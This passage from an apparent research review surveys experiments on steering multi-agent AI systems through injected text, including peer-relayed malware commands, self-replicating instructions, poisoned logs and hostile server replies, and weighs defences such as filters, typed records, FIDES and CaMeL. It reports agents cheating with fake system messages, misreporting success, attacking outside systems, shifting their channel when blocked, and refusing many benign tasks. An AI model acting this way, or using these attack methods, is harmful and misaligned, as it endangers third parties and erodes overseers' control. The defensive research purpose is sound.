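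The wording changed along with the source, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that agents comply more readily with other agents than with users. The user asked for something obviously harmful, while the report described a technical problem that needed fixing. GPT-4o might also have acted on the same report if a user had sent it.

Some of the teams' mistakes came from poor communication. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised malicious code and wrote warnings beside it, but it reported success to the coordinator without mentioning the warnings, so the coordinator told it to run the code.

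*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a six-agent system designed to resemble one in commercial use. Without the paper's defences, 31.2% of the injections succeeded. This is lower than the rates Triedman and colleagues reported, but the figure pools all 14 attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works reliably.

### The same request from a user, a document and a peer

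Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared sources more directly. They tried to make 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, install malware on a test machine. The malicious request reached the agent in one of three ways:

- a user sent it;
- the agent found it hidden in a document while answering a user's harmless question;
- another agent found it in a document and, having no command shell of its own, passed the command to the agent being tested.

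Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the malware when the request came from a user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from a document and all 18 when it came from a peer agent. These figures can overstate the chance that a given message works, because Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. A model that ran the malware in only 10% of independent attempts would have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85).

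The paper's detailed results allow a fairer comparison. Each prompt combined one of three commands with one of two messages, either a demand for urgent action or an instruction to disregard what the model knew. The table shows how many of the 18 models ran the malware with each prompt.

| Prompt | From a user | From a document | Through a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message, command 1 | 14 | 9 | 17 |
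| Urgent message, command 2 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Urgent message, command 3 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Disregard message, command 1 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| Disregard message, command 2 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Disregard message, command 3 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| All prompts (out of 108) | 80 (74%) | 63 (58%) | 88 (81%) |

By this count, the peer route succeeded only slightly more often than the user route, but its lead over the document route was larger. With two of the six prompts, the peer route succeeded least often of the three.

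Some individual models behaved very differently depending on where the prompts came from. Llama 4 ran the malware with none of the six prompts when they came from a user or a document, but with four when they came through a peer. Claude 4 Opus ran it with two prompts from a user, one from a document and five through a peer. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so something about the peer condition made these models less cautious.

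Trust in peers may not explain the result, because other conditions also changed. The tested agent received only the command from its peer, without the suspicious message that surrounded it in the other conditions. Llama 4 had identified all six of the user's prompts as malicious, perhaps because of that message. The tested agent's instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so it was a subordinate receiving an order, whereas the agents in the July incident were reading notes from strangers.

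The peer route could also fail at an extra step, since the first agent had to pass the command on. That step would tend to lower the peer rate and removing the suspicious message would tend to raise it, so the net effect is unknown.

Requests from peer agents were not always the most dangerous, because the outcome also depended on the tool. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking network connections. Requests from users and documents still got the malicious command through it on all three, but requests from peers failed on all three because the receiving agent extracted the network address and dropped the rest. When the agents had a more flexible tool, peer requests worked again on the same three models.

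To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to keep the text, the tool and the agent's instructions the same, and change only whether the text appeared to come from a user, a webpage or a peer. Neither paper did this, so their results do not establish how much of the difference in how models respond to these sources is due to trust. The results still show that operators should not treat a model's refusal of a user's request as evidence that it will refuse the same action when a peer is involved.

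### How far a message can travel

An instruction that tells each agent to repeat it can spread through a whole team. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an early study of such instructions, tested chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker controlled an email, a PDF or a webpage that the first agent read. The other agents had jobs such as summarising or editing and never saw the original text. The baseline was an instruction that did not copy itself.

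Triedman and colleagues cite a success rate of over 80% for the self-copying version with GPT-4o. Lee and Tiwari found that self-copying raised the success rate of scams, malware and manipulated content by 13.92% for GPT-4o and 209% for GPT-3.5 when every agent could see all earlier messages. These increases are relative to the baseline, not in percentage points.

Restricting what agents could see lowered the self-copying version's success rate by about 20%. It hurt the baseline version more, which struggled to get beyond two agents. But the baseline version was better at stealing data, a task that required at least three agents to cooperate, by 8.48% on average in longer chains with a fully shared history. Lee and Tiwari think this was because copying the instruction made an already complex job harder.

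They also simulated small towns in which 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs. One agent started with the instruction, which reached all the others after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of ten and about 10.7 in a town of 50. The larger town had five times as many agents but took only a little over twice as long, as one would expect when each steered agent steers more than one other.

The instruction lasted only if agents remembered it. Each agent could retrieve three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the instruction an average score of 1.94, and it stopped spreading after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a request for a high score, the average rose to 10.00 and the instruction spread through the town. If a shared memory store uses a model to decide what to keep, agents can therefore steer that model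 too.

These towns are weak evidence about how teams of security agents would behave. The agents had no work to do, and the researchers infected the first one by replacing its system instructions, which requires far more control than a peer would usually have. Agents with a demanding task might pay less attention to an irrelevant message, or more attention to one that seemed helpful.

### Logs and telemetry

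Some of the strongest evidence on false information comes from tests of agents that repair computer systems. These agents read telemetry (the logs, performance measurements and request records a system produces) to find the cause of a fault and propose a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider with no access to the telemetry itself could mislead such agents.

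The attacker could only send requests to a public website. Systems often record part of a malformed request when they log the error it causes, so the attacker's text ends up in the logs. On one application, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text. Penetration-testing agents send many malformed requests as part of their work, so a defensive agent could read text from their traffic even if no one tried to set up a channel between them.

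Pasquini and colleagues tested two types of agent on three simulated applications, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each attack tried to make the agent add an untrusted source of software, install an outdated version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations of agent, application, model and attack goal five times.

The attack reportedly succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs, although the paper's count of 20 failed runs implies 89%. GPT-4o proposed the malicious repair in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Success was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application where the attacker's text could appear only in recorded web addresses, which distorted the text.

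The attack depended on how the text was written. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a repair that helped the agent appear to complete its task, rather than telling it to abandon the task. As a baseline, Pasquini and colleagues put ten standard prompt injections into the logs in the same way and tried each one three times on the combination of application, agent and model that had seemed easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs.

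This comparison is more informative than those between users and peers because only the text changed, while the channel, agent and model stayed the same. With no successes in thirty runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, but that would be far below the rate for the false explanation. An agent that reliably rejects suspicious orders may therefore still be easy to mislead about the facts. The July incident fits this pattern, since agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after a peer demonstrated a working method, and most had not been assigned to do so.

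The agents also made the false explanation more convincing. In one example, an agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. Anyone checking the report would have found an accurate, non-public detail, which could make the false cause easier to believe. Another agent reading the report would receive a stronger case than the one the attacker had written.

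The 90% success rate may overstate the danger in ordinary use. The attacker's own requests caused the errors, and the applications had no real fault that the agent could have found instead. An agent investigating a real breakdown might find better evidence of its cause. The experiment also counted a run as successful if the agent proposed the harmful repair, even if no one carried it out.

The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to judge whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim. They checked 20 of its decisions and found no mistakes. The check was worthwhile because Triedman and colleagues had tried classifying their own results with GPT-4o-mini and found that it missed too many successful attacks.

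Security logs are at least as exposed, since part of their purpose is to record what attackers do. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that decoy systems increase the exposure, because they invite attackers to interact and some let attackers write anything.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on three jobs a security assistant might do: classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. Each condition used 200 logs. The paper treats planted log text as a distinct kind of prompt injection because the text is part of the evidence the model has to analyse. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so stronger models might respond differently.

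### Replies from attacked hosts

Agents that attack a system have to read its replies, and their assignment can make a malicious reply seem relevant. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report that all 14 of their attack variants succeeded against CAI, an open-source framework for AI hacking tools. The attacker controlled the web server the agent was examining. In the example they describe in detail, the agent accepted a command from the server within 20 seconds, and the researchers stopped the agent just before the command ran.

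The agent had been told to look for vulnerabilities, and the malicious text was written to look like one. When the agent found an encoded command, it decoded it as part of its analysis and then prepared to run it as a test. An agent with a different job might have had no reason to do either. CAI had marked the server's reply as data that the model should not obey, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the marking led the model to trust the content.

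One variant made the agent send its environment settings, including a key for a paid AI service, to the server. This would be especially damaging if many runs shared the key, because one hijacked agent could expose every run.

The 100% figure is less general than it sounds because the tests covered only CAI, which comes from the first author's company. Many of the 14 variants also disguised similar commands in different ways, so their success is weaker evidence than successes against 14 different tools would be. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning did not test agents that read the same text while doing other work, so the role of the assignment is plausible but unmeasured.

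Defenders can exploit the same weakness. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, which plants prompt injections in its replies to disrupt AI agents that attack it. A penetration-testing agent could therefore encounter such an injection on a legitimate, well-defended system. If the agent copied the injection into its report, it would also reach the agent's teammates, even if the defenders only meant to stop an intruder.

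### Files left in storage

Triedman and colleagues observed one case that closely resembles an agent finding leftover files in shared storage. They asked a team of AutoGen agents to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained malicious files for other tests. After completing the task, the team explored the folder unprompted, found one of the malicious files and ran it.

A single case gives no success rate, but it shows why experiments that place a text directly in front of an agent measure only part of the risk. A stored file can steer an agent only if the agent finds it and then acts on it. Lupinacci and colleagues designed their malicious passage to be easy to retrieve, so the 58% in the table applies to agents that were very likely to read it.

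Suppose an agent working in a large store had a 5% chance of opening a particular file and a 58% chance of acting on it once opened. Its overall chance of being steered would be 0.05 × 0.58, or 2.9%. This is much lower than the published rate, but one file would still steer about 35 of 1,200 agents. If one of those agents then told the others where to look, their chance of opening the file would quickly rise above 5%.

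Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that an attack is more likely to succeed when the agent is more likely to read the planted text. Their attack succeeded in 97% of runs on a social-network application and 92% on an online shop. They attribute most of the difference to the shop producing more telemetry that the attacker could not affect, which made the agent less likely to come across the planted text. The difference was small because the agents were searching for an explanation of the errors.

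### Influence without an attacker

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied two agents that had ordinary work to do on the same computing cluster. No outsider tried to influence them, whereas all the experiments above used text designed to cause harm. The two agents shared Slurm, a program that decides whose jobs run and when. Each model had 100 runs in each role, with 1,000 agents in total.

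Some agents tried to cheat, including by interfering with the other agent by changing its jobs or sending it fake system messages. The researchers identified these attempts from the agents' commands, jobs and messages, without relying on another model's judgement. One model accounted for most of the cheating, so an average rate across all models would be misleading.

An agent that sends a peer a message posing as the system is trying to steer that peer by claiming the system's authority. Such messages are evidence that some agents will try this without an attacker involved, at least in a deliberately permissive environment, but counting them does not show whether the recipients believed them or changed what they did.

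Agents can also influence each other through ordinary requests. In one transcript from the same experiment, an agent considered whether giving way to the other agent earlier had led to the loss of one of its own jobs. It concluded that a hardware failure would have ended the job anyway. Giving way changed the order of work without any deception. Whether this counts as steering depends on whether the operator wanted the agents to negotiate. In a capability evaluation, the same request would be a failure of isolation.

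Any message may cause an agent to pause, reread its task and change its plan, even if the message contains nothing useful. To measure the effect of a message's content, researchers would need to compare a peer's real message with an irrelevant one of similar length, as well as with no message. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of the interruption for the effect of the content.

### Larger groups, longer runs and newer models

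These experiments did not reproduce the number of agents or the length of the runs in the July incident. The largest group in Lee and Tiwari's simulations had 50 agents, compared with about 1,200 on OpenAI's message board. Pasquini and colleagues limited each agent to 35 steps, while many of the July transcripts were as long as dozens of novels. An agent that rejects a suggestion once may accept it after many peers repeat it over several hours, or after its own ideas fail. Longer runs could also give agents more time to notice and correct mistakes.

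The researchers also set up the channels in advance and decided which agent would read which page, log or message. OpenAI's agents found their own channel and moved their messages into directory names when the old method stopped working. An experiment with fixed channels cannot measure how likely agents are to create a new one, or how quickly other agents would find it.

Agents in the July incident also had a stronger reason to look for help, because many of them had impossible tasks and plenty of budget left. In the experiments, the task was usually possible, and an ordinary answer would have satisfied the user. The published rates could therefore be too low for agents that are stuck on a task with budget left.

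It is also uncertain how well these results apply to newer models, because most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to mislead with telemetry than GPT-4o, which suggests that better models may notice more warning signs. But improvements in one setting do not always carry over to another. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the malware with only one of Lupinacci and colleagues' six prompts when the prompts came from a user, but with four when they came through a peer agent.

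More capable models may also do more damage once steered. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-3.5 was infected less often than GPT-4o, largely because it made mistakes. In the self-copying attacks that failed, GPT-3.5 ignored the instruction only 9% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o didn't ignore the instruction, it copied it more accurately than GPT-3.5 and was better at carrying it out.

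These success rates are most useful as a worst case to an operator planning how to divide agents into cells. They are far above 2%, the rate at which steering begins to spread among agents with 50 readers each. But researchers chose or tuned these texts because they worked, and most of what agents write to each other is not meant to take control of another agent. None of these experiments measured the rate for an ordinary note from a peer, which could be much lower.

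Researchers could still compare groups of agents with and without a message board, which the July investigations did not do. If 5% of agents without the board attacked outside systems and 10% of those with it did, and agents acted independently, researchers would need about 430 agents in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But agents that share a board influence each other, so ten agents in one group provide less information than ten separate ones. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 between members, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 2,400 agents in each condition. That is a large experiment by academic standards, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the period that METR examined.

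## Tests of defences that limit what another agent's text can do

Agents in a team have to read each other's findings, so the operator needs to control how a report can affect the agent that reads it. Some defences rely on a language model, which filters the report or learns to treat it sceptically. Others use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can do after reading the report.

Researchers test many of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which one agent does office tasks such as paying bills and booking travel. They plant an injection in the data the agent reads, then measure how often the agent carries it out (attack success) and how often it completes the user's task (utility). The tasks include no penetration testing or alert triage, so the results are only indirect evidence about security teams. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the benchmark for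 giving every defence the same fixed injections, because a defence can score well by recognising their superficial features.

### Filters and marked text

A filter checks text before the agent reads it. Some filters are small classifiers that flag a passage as a likely injection so that software can remove it. DataFilter instead uses a language model to delete suspicious instructions and keep the rest.

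Marking leaves the untrusted text in place but is meant to make clearer which text is trusted. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task.

AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against both marking methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive attack, which revises the injection after each attempt, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers broke 12 published defences in total, including some against jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

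Classifiers did little better. The automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. On a selected set of scenarios, human contestants collectively beat every defence, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases.

These are worst-case results. The attack on the classifiers used each classifier's confidence score as feedback, and the researchers deliberately did not limit computing power. An agent leaving a note for another agent would rarely have either advantage.

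Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker that knew only whether an injection had worked and had six rounds to improve it. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, adapting the injection raised attack success from 0.0% to 28.0% with PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% with a third filter, ProtectAI. Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. All three filters lowered that rate, but none brought it below the 11% at which steering would die out in a cell of ten agents.

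The results also depended on how precisely the user had specified the task. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. An exploit-testing agent told to follow up a scanner's findings is closer to the second case.

On every model, PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed.

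Exact checks are more reliable if the operator knows what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to test whether nine configurations would leak secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked the model's output before delivery. An operator could use a similar check to keep known passwords out of shared reports, but cannot list in advance every sentence that might mislead another agent.

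### Why filtering is weak for security work

Security agents have legitimate reasons to exchange prompt injections as well as exploit code. A scanner that finds a prompt injection on a client's website, for example, needs to report it. One agent may treat the injected text as evidence while another follows it as an instruction, so a filter cannot classify the text reliably from its wording.

Suppose a team exchanges 1,000 reports, of which 20 contain an injection aimed at the reader and 500 others contain legitimate attack material. A filter that catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 30% of the legitimate material would stop 18 injections and 150 useful reports. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, and two injections would get through.

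*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends stripping out invisible text and having an intermediate layer rephrase the messages agents send each other. Stripping invisible text from reports does little harm if the originals are kept as evidence. Rephrasing may break an instruction that must be copied word for word to spread, but it would also break exploit code, which must stay exact. It doesn't stop false claims, because an accurate paraphrase repeats them.

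### The same finding as free text and as a typed record

An alternative is to keep the attack material out of the message. Suppose a scanner finds an apparent weakness in a web server on a client's network and reports it to an exploit-testing agent.

If the scanner reports in free text, it might give the server's address, quote part of the server's reply, explain the weakness and suggest a test. Any text the server sent could then enter the tester's scratchpad as part of the scanner's report.

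The operator could instead require a record with four fields:

- **host:** one of the addresses the client has authorised for testing;
- **port:** a whole number from 1 to 65,535, identifying a service on that host;
- **evidence hash:** a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's reply, which stays in a separate store;
- **provenance:** the scanner's identity, its run, and the origin of the evidence.

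An ordinary program would reject any record that did not fit the required format. The scanner should fill in only the host and port. The evidence store should calculate the hash, because a scanner that could write it would have room for 32 characters of its own choosing in a 256-bit field. The infrastructure should add the provenance. With 256 authorised hosts, the scanner's own fields could carry at most 24 bits per record, 8 for the host and 16 for the port.

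The entries below follow from the design of the record and are not test results.

| Problem | Free text | Typed record |
|---|---|---|
| The server's reply contains an instruction | The tester may obey it | Blocked, unless the tester opens the evidence |
| The report names a host outside the agreed test | The tester may attack it | Blocked by the list of authorised hosts |
| Another agent poses as the scanner | The tester may believe it | Blocked if agents cannot write the provenance field |
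| Someone changes the evidence after the scan | The tester may not notice | Detected, because the hash no longer matches |
| The evidence file is dangerous to open | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| The finding is false but well formed | Not blocked | Not blocked |

A hostile server can produce a false finding by imitating a vulnerable service. Every field in the record would be valid, but the tester would waste time on a decoy. If the false finding pointed to a fragile machine, the test could crash it. A second scan would catch some of the scanner's own mistakes, but the server could imitate the vulnerable service both times. The operator can still limit the damage by capping the number of tests per host and requiring human approval for machines whose failure would cause serious harm.

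The record also gives the location of the weakness but not its type. The operator could add a field with a fixed list of weakness types, but the list would not cover a new type of flaw. If the tester has to read the evidence, it could do so in a fresh sandbox that holds no credentials and can reach only the host in question. An instruction in the evidence might still steer the tester, but the tester could do little except attack the host that supplied the instruction.

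### What a signature proves

An operator can sign records as well as restrict their form. The signing key should be kept in a gateway outside the sandboxes, so that agents cannot copy or share it. The gateway would identify the run that submitted a record, add the recipient, the time and a serial number, and then sign the record. Before the tester saw the record, other software would check the signature and reject anything altered, misaddressed or repeated. This would avoid two weaknesses of the signatures that agents invented in July: nobody vouched for the keys, and one agent relied on a signature it had not checked.

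Even a well-designed signature would not make a record true or safe, and signed exploit code is as dangerous to run as unsigned code. If a server sends false data that leads the scanner to report a false finding, the gateway will sign that finding. If an injection takes over the scanner, the gateway will sign whatever the scanner submits in the correct form.

Signatures could increase the risk if an agent treats "signed" as "safe", because a genuine record based on a hostile server's reply still has low integrity. Software should therefore use the signature to decide whether to deliver a record, and the provenance to decide what the recipient may do with it.

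Signatures also help when an operator discovers that an agent was compromised, because the operator can use them to find and withdraw every record from that agent. Finding later work that relied on those records requires provenance to carry over from one agent to the next, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends.

### Readers without tools

Some reports cannot fit into a few fixed fields. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to varying degrees:

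- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another program or model combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** a model with tools makes the plan, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.
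- **Code, then execute:** the planning model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation:** software removes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it.

Map-reduce could suit alert triage. If 100 quarantined models each read one log file and answer only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", a malicious log can cause a wrong answer about itself but cannot affect the other 99 answers.

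The dual-LLM design allows more complicated work. For example, the planner might ask the quarantined model to find a software version in a server's reply. Ordinary software stores the answer as a variable, which the planner can pass to a scanning tool without seeing its value. The server can report a false version, but its reply never enters the planner's prompt.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse ten applications but do not measure attack success. The application closest to security work is a coding agent that needs untrusted documentation. In their safest design for this agent, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, whose names are limited to perhaps 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion if the format is strict enough.

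A thirty-character limit on names may be too loose, because a short instruction can fit in that space. The coding agent would also lose all explanations and examples, and an exploit-testing agent could rarely work without such details.

The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents with narrow jobs, which fits how many penetration-testing teams already divide their work.

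### FIDES: labels on data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, combines a quarantined model with the integrity and confidentiality labels of classical security theory. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it handles each piece of data:

1. A tool returns data with a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it.
2. If adding the data to the planner's prompt would make the prompt's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
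3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the operator's policy. The policy can require that only trusted text influenced the decision to make the call.

This partly solves the problem of the repair agent losing its privileges when it reads an untrusted report, because the agent can handle the report as a variable instead.

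Sometimes the planner has to know something about the report before it can choose an action. FIDES lets it request an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and adds the type to the label. An operator could then allow a yes-or-no answer to influence an action but forbid free text from doing so. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, but a false "yes" can still do harm if the question is whether to wipe a server.

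In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 20 against an agent that discarded unnecessary tools before starting, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. None succeeded against the ordinary agent either when the researchers added labels and policy checks to it. The checks therefore stopped the attacks, while FIDES's hidden variables mainly helped the agent complete more work.

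| Agent running on GPT-4o | Injections that succeeded | Average share of tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The averages weight AgentDojo's four office environments equally. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

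The zero result is weaker evidence than it looks because Costa and colleagues used one type of fixed attack and labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. The labels therefore covered every place where an injection could appear in the test. A real operator would have to decide which sources to distrust without knowing where attacks would come from.

The researchers also left out the restricted answer types because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. Security teams would need them more often, since an agent's next step usually depends on what the last scan found. FIDES failed some tasks in which the next step depended on what the agent had read. For example, it blocked payments when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

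FIDES also falls short of noninterference. It controls where data goes, but an observer might still learn something secret from which actions the agent takes. An injection can also make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary without causing any forbidden action, and in alert triage a false summary may be all the attacker wants.

### CaMeL: a plan that data cannot rewrite

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's possible actions before it reads any untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and a policy uses these tags to allow or deny each tool call.

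Suppose the operator wants an agent to scan ten servers and run a particular test on any with outdated software. The program would scan each server, have the quarantined model extract the version number, and run the test if the number was too low. A hostile server could trigger or prevent its own test by reporting a false version number, but it could not add an eleventh server or a new kind of test, because the program includes only those ten servers and that one test.

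A fixed program is less suitable for developing a new exploit, because the agent cannot foresee every step and revises its approach after each response. CaMeL therefore seems more useful for routine scans and handing over findings than for the most open-ended part of penetration testing.

In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that tracking information flow can also slow agents down substantially, which would matter for urgent alerts.

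CaMeL complements a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email containing secrets. CaMeL can check where the email's contents came from and who may receive them. The sandbox is still needed to contain any code the agent runs.

### Protected agents in an unprotected team

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and a team can be insecure even if every member uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to send the details to an outsider as well.

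The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. A coordinator that copied a scanner's free-text report into its orders for an exploit tester would create the same problem.

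Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a trusted message that the receiving planner reads and data held in variables that it cannot read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when passed between agents. A coordinator could tell the exploit tester to "test the service in the attached record" without exposing the tester's planner to the record's contents.

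The researchers tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among teams of specialised agents. They ran 949 attack cases for each of five models in each condition. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering caused all of the successes against agents with their own CaMeL, about nine in total.

The averages combine models with very different results. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. The test therefore shows little about how much CaMeL would protect GPT-5.5 from stronger attacks.

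On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. An operator that already accepts the drop in completed tasks from CaMeL therefore has little reason to leave messages between agents unprotected.

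This test again used fixed attacks. The researchers also switched off the policies on sources and readers, so they tested whether injections could change a team's plan but not whether false data could pass through permitted actions. Their teams were hierarchies in which each agent took instructions from one parent. *SafeFlow* (2026) proposes a broader approach that tracks labels across delegated tasks and messages. This approach delays the most consequential actions until it has checked the whole path from the original source.

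### Adaptive tests of the stricter designs

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, none of which was an information-flow system like FIDES or CaMeL. Their result is strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise attacks, but it does not show that every defence fails against an adaptive attacker.

Ma and colleagues included defences of this kind in their 2026 tests. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls, ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user, and DRIFT limits the agent to a plan but also has a language model judge possible conflicts. The adaptive attack raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks were generally more effective against defences that, like DRIFT, rely on a model while the agent is working.

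In the main tests, attacks against Progent, ROPE and DRIFT succeeded at most 11% of the time, even when users did not specify which action to take. Progent and ROPE also reduced utility by no more than 7 percentage points. Several of the researchers had developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) independently tests Progent on an open-weight model. Attack success fell from 4.2% to 2.6% under the adaptive attack, so adapting gave the attacker no advantage. The study has not been peer reviewed, reports a sample size of only three, and leaves CaMeL and stronger attacks for future work.

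These designs resist reworded attacks because they label a text by its source, so a more persuasive version gets the same label. Attacks based on rewording therefore test the designs where they are strongest. A harder test would target mislabelled sources, policies that permit too much, and bugs in the interpreter or policy checker.

### Training and prompting agents to distrust peers

Developers can also try to make the model that reads another agent's text more resistant to instructions in it. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, for example, train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried.

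Recent models resist old attacks much better, as GPT-5.5's result without CaMeL shows. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general resistance, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model covered by large-scale testing. More caution can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no injection, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

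Most of this research concerns instructions planted by an outsider. Peers are harder to deal with because an agent in a team has to believe some of what its teammates report. In July, the most influential message demonstrated a method that worked, so an agent trained only to detect lies or hidden commands might still have followed it. A more practical rule would let an agent use information from its peers but not take permission from them, so a teammate's approval would not authorise it to attack something outside its task.

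OpenAI plans to expand its training on interactions between agents to make them "adversarially robust over non-verified channels". It has not published results for this training. As evidence on prompting, it offers a preliminary claim that its production system prompt and harness (the software around the model) can cut attacks on outsiders more than a hundredfold.

The claim is self-reported, and OpenAI's technical report does not give the original rate or the number of runs. One passage attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness and another to the Codex harness. The word "can" in the claim also suggests that the reduction may have been smaller in some conditions.

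The number of agents that still attack despite a defence depends on how many would attack without it. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six attacking, and other agents could copy their methods. A useful test would therefore put a few misbehaving agents in contact with agents that have the production prompt and measure how many join them.

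If the result holds up, the prompt would be easy to add to other controls. Instructions to stay within the task might reduce attacks on outsiders while still letting the agent attempt the exploit, whereas OpenAI's standard filters block most attempts at ExploitGym. OpenAI does not report how its production prompt affected the agents' scores.

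## Tests and adopted practice for sandboxes, networks, credentials and shared services

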